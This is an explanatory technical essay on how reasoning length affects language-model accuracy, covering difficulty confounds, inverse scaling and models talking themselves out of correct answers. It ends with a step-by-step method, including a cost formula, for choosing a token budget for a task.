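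Accuracy can fall as solutions get longer simply because a model writes more on harder problems. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), a small Nemotron model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and accuracy fell steadily as length increased. The paper takes this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive, but a curve that pools all 30 problems could fall because of difficulty alone. Difficulty could also explain the paper's finding that wrong solutions contain more fruitless self-reflection than right ones of similar length.

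Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that models write more on harder problems, then tried to control for difficulty. They kept only problems for which a model had produced both short and long chains, dividing short from long at that model's median length. They also classed the problems as easy or hard by the average accuracy of all eight models in the study. The table shows the share of correct answers for the six reasoning models.

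| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R1-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On easy problems, shorter chains were more accurate for every model. On hard problems, R1's long chains were less accurate than its short ones, while Qwen3-32B's long chains were about twice as accurate as its short ones. The other four models showed differences of 5 points or less. Preferring the shortest answer on such problems would therefore improve R1's accuracy but greatly reduce Qwen3-32B's.

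Agarwal and colleagues think training is the cause, because the GRPO algorithm used for R1 has a length bias. The evidence is mixed. DAPO, an algorithm meant to reduce that bias, produced much the same pattern on easy problems. R1-32B was trained on R1's solutions, yet its long chains did no worse than its short ones on hard problems.

The comparison only partly separates the effect of length from that of difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues seem to pool the chains within each test, so a problem with seven long chains and one short one still counts more toward the long-chain average than the short-chain average. A safer method would be to subtract each problem's short-chain accuracy from its long-chain accuracy and then average the differences.

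Even that wouldn't show that length causes mistakes, because an early mistake can also make a chain longer. To learn what extra reasoning does, researchers have to vary the amount themselves, with a budget or an effort setting, on the same problems.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Inverse scaling means performance gets worse as resources increase. Gema and colleagues looked for it in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), using artificial tasks that each isolate one ability. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, the tasks included counting questions with distracting details and prediction problems where some of the data had only a misleading connection to the answer. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by reinforcing wrong approaches and amplifying mistakes.

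A simple count takes one line, so a model that keeps reasoning has only the distracting details left to consider, which could lead it to a wrong answer. In a prediction problem, longer reasoning could give the model more chances to find a pattern that isn't real. The researchers designed these tasks to expose particular weaknesses, so the results show that inverse scaling can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

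Long chains can also lose accuracy through small mistakes that add up. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues, who found that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain gets longer, and that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. A simple model reproduces both results. Suppose a problem is split into k equal steps, and the chance of a mistake at each step is

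0.002 + 10/k².

The first term is a small risk that comes with any step, and the second falls as the steps get smaller and easier. The chance of finishing without a mistake is 58% with 20 steps, 75% with 70, and 36% with 500. A stronger model might handle larger steps, which would lower the 10 to 2.5. Its best length would then be about 35 steps instead of 70, and its chance of success would be 87%.

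The best length also depends on the domain. Yang, Ma and Lin (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, found that longer chains lowered performance in some domains and that each domain had its own best range of lengths. They then trained a model on its own shortest correct solutions. The resulting model did about as well in mathematics as the model that had supplied the initial training solutions.

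Overthinking more often wastes tokens than changes an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after settling on their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly samples answers at points along each reasoning chain and estimates that, on average across six models, 64.3% of thinking is excess. The models used an average of 8,281 thinking tokens per question, so about 5,300 would be excess.

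These percentages exaggerate the possible savings because they rely on hindsight. A model that checks its answer and finds no mistake couldn't have known beforehand that the check would change nothing. Stopping early makes the most sense on easy questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for very little gain, while reasoning too little on hard ones.

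Overthinking does harm when the model abandons a correct answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to stop two 32-billion-parameter models at every multiple of 500 tokens up to 16,000. On 60 AIME problems, accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off and peaked at around 12,000 tokens. The better model, R1-32B, scored about 28% at 500 tokens, 54% at 8,000 and 56% at 12,000, then fell to 55%. That drop is smaller than one problem in 60, so the levelling off is much better established than the decline.

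In one case, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had rechecked the boundary cases, decided that it had counted some arrangements twice, and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 examples in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, the text seemed to break down.

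The paper's counts of how often this happens are less reliable. It reports 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, which would be a net gain of 111 correct answers on a test with 60 problems. Beyond 12,000 tokens, it reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55, although accuracy hardly moved. The individual cases are good evidence that models abandon correct answers, but the counts can't establish the length at which models do this more often than they fix wrong ones.

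Forcing a model to continue may itself cause errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at 312 solutions in which R1-32B had gone past 8,000 tokens without being forced to, and found that accuracy fell with length there too. But this comparison again mixes length with difficulty, because the model determined which problems got the longest solutions.

Effort settings avoid that problem, since the same model can answer the same questions at each level. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test of physical reasoning. The model sees seven pictures taken inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with a pendulum and a balloon. Between one picture and the next, someone does something to the apparatus from outside, and the model has to work out what it was. An answer counts only if all six steps are right.

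Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on 200 questions from 59.5% to 74.0% but reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. With that many questions, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more effort can draw a model's attention to details in the pictures that it then misreads. Later reasoning steps build on the misreading. This is plausible, because reasoning in words can't correct a misread picture. Alternatively, Gemini may have run out of output tokens, since the initial limit was the same at both effort levels, though models could get a further call to complete an answer.

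The results also varied by apparatus. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on one with driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on one with stressed transparent material under polarised light. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the drop is a difference of two questions and could easily be chance.

### Finding the useful limit for a task

A published curve shows where longer thinking stopped improving one model's results on one set of questions, but a user's model and questions may be different. The following procedure finds that point for a particular job.

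1. Collect at least 100 or 200 real questions with known answers, and set aside some of them for a final check. The mix of easy and hard questions should match the intended use.
2. Choose four or five budgets, each two to four times the last, or use the available effort settings. Run every question the same number of times at each one. Record the total cost, including input tokens, and count how many answers hit the length limit.
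3. Score the answer the system would actually submit, not the best of its drafts.
4. Compare the same questions at neighbouring budgets, counting those gained and those lost.
5. Work out whether each increase is worth its cost, and confirm the chosen budget on the questions set aside.

Running the model separately at each budget is better than scoring one long run at several points. A 2026 review of capability metrics by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that the two methods agree only if the model works the same way regardless of what it expects to happen later. A model that knows it has 2,000 tokens may go straight for an answer, while one with 100,000 may use the first 2,000 to compare approaches.

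If many answers hit the length limit, the curve may reflect the limit rather than the effect of reasoning. The remedy is to rerun those questions with a higher limit before concluding that longer reasoning hurts.

The fourth step guards against mistaking luck for a real difference. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference in questions solved is about the square root of the number of questions whose result changed. Suppose a larger budget solves 18 new questions out of 200 and loses 8. The net gain is 10 questions and the standard error is √26, or about 5, so the improvement is probably real. If it instead solved 14 new questions and lost 12, the standard error would be the same but the net gain would be only 2, which could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues compared effort levels in October 2026 and found that tasks were lost at higher effort at about the rate expected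 by chance.

The fifth step requires deciding what a right answer is worth. In this invented example, tokens cost $10 per million, and the last two columns show, per question, the value of right answers minus token cost.

| Tokens per question | Accuracy | Cost | Net value if a right answer is worth $1 | Net value if it is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | $0.02 | $0.50 | $2.58 |
| 8,000 | 64% | $0.08 | $0.56 | $3.12 |
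| 32,000 | 70% | $0.32 | $0.38 | $3.18 |
| 128,000 | 71% | $1.28 | −$0.57 | $2.27 |

The best budget is 8,000 tokens if a right answer is worth $1 and 32,000 if it is worth $5, although accuracy is highest at 128,000 in both cases. Where the curve is straight on a logarithmic axis, there is a shortcut. If a right answer is worth V and each tenfold increase adds a fraction b to accuracy, the net value is V(a + b log₁₀ x) − x, where x is the spending per question. This is greatest when

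x = Vb / ln 10 ≈ Vb / 2.3.

In the example, accuracy rises by 18 points between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, so b is about 0.15. The best amount to spend is then about 6.5 cents on an answer worth $1 and 33 cents on one worth $5, which agrees with the table. The formula assumes that a wrong answer costs nothing beyond its tokens and that every point of accuracy is equally valuable. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, for instance when a person no longer has to check the results.

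If accuracy levels off at different budgets for easy and hard questions, it may help to treat the two groups separately. The sorting has to use something other than the runs being compared, such as an earlier set of runs. Otherwise, questions that the model failed by chance at the small budget will be sorted as hard, and their scores will tend to rise at the larger budget even if the extra thinking doesn't help. The system also needs a way to recognise a hard question before it has the answer.

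The whole test is worth repeating when the model changes, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens for the same questions, or may keep improving at a token budget where the old one had stopped.
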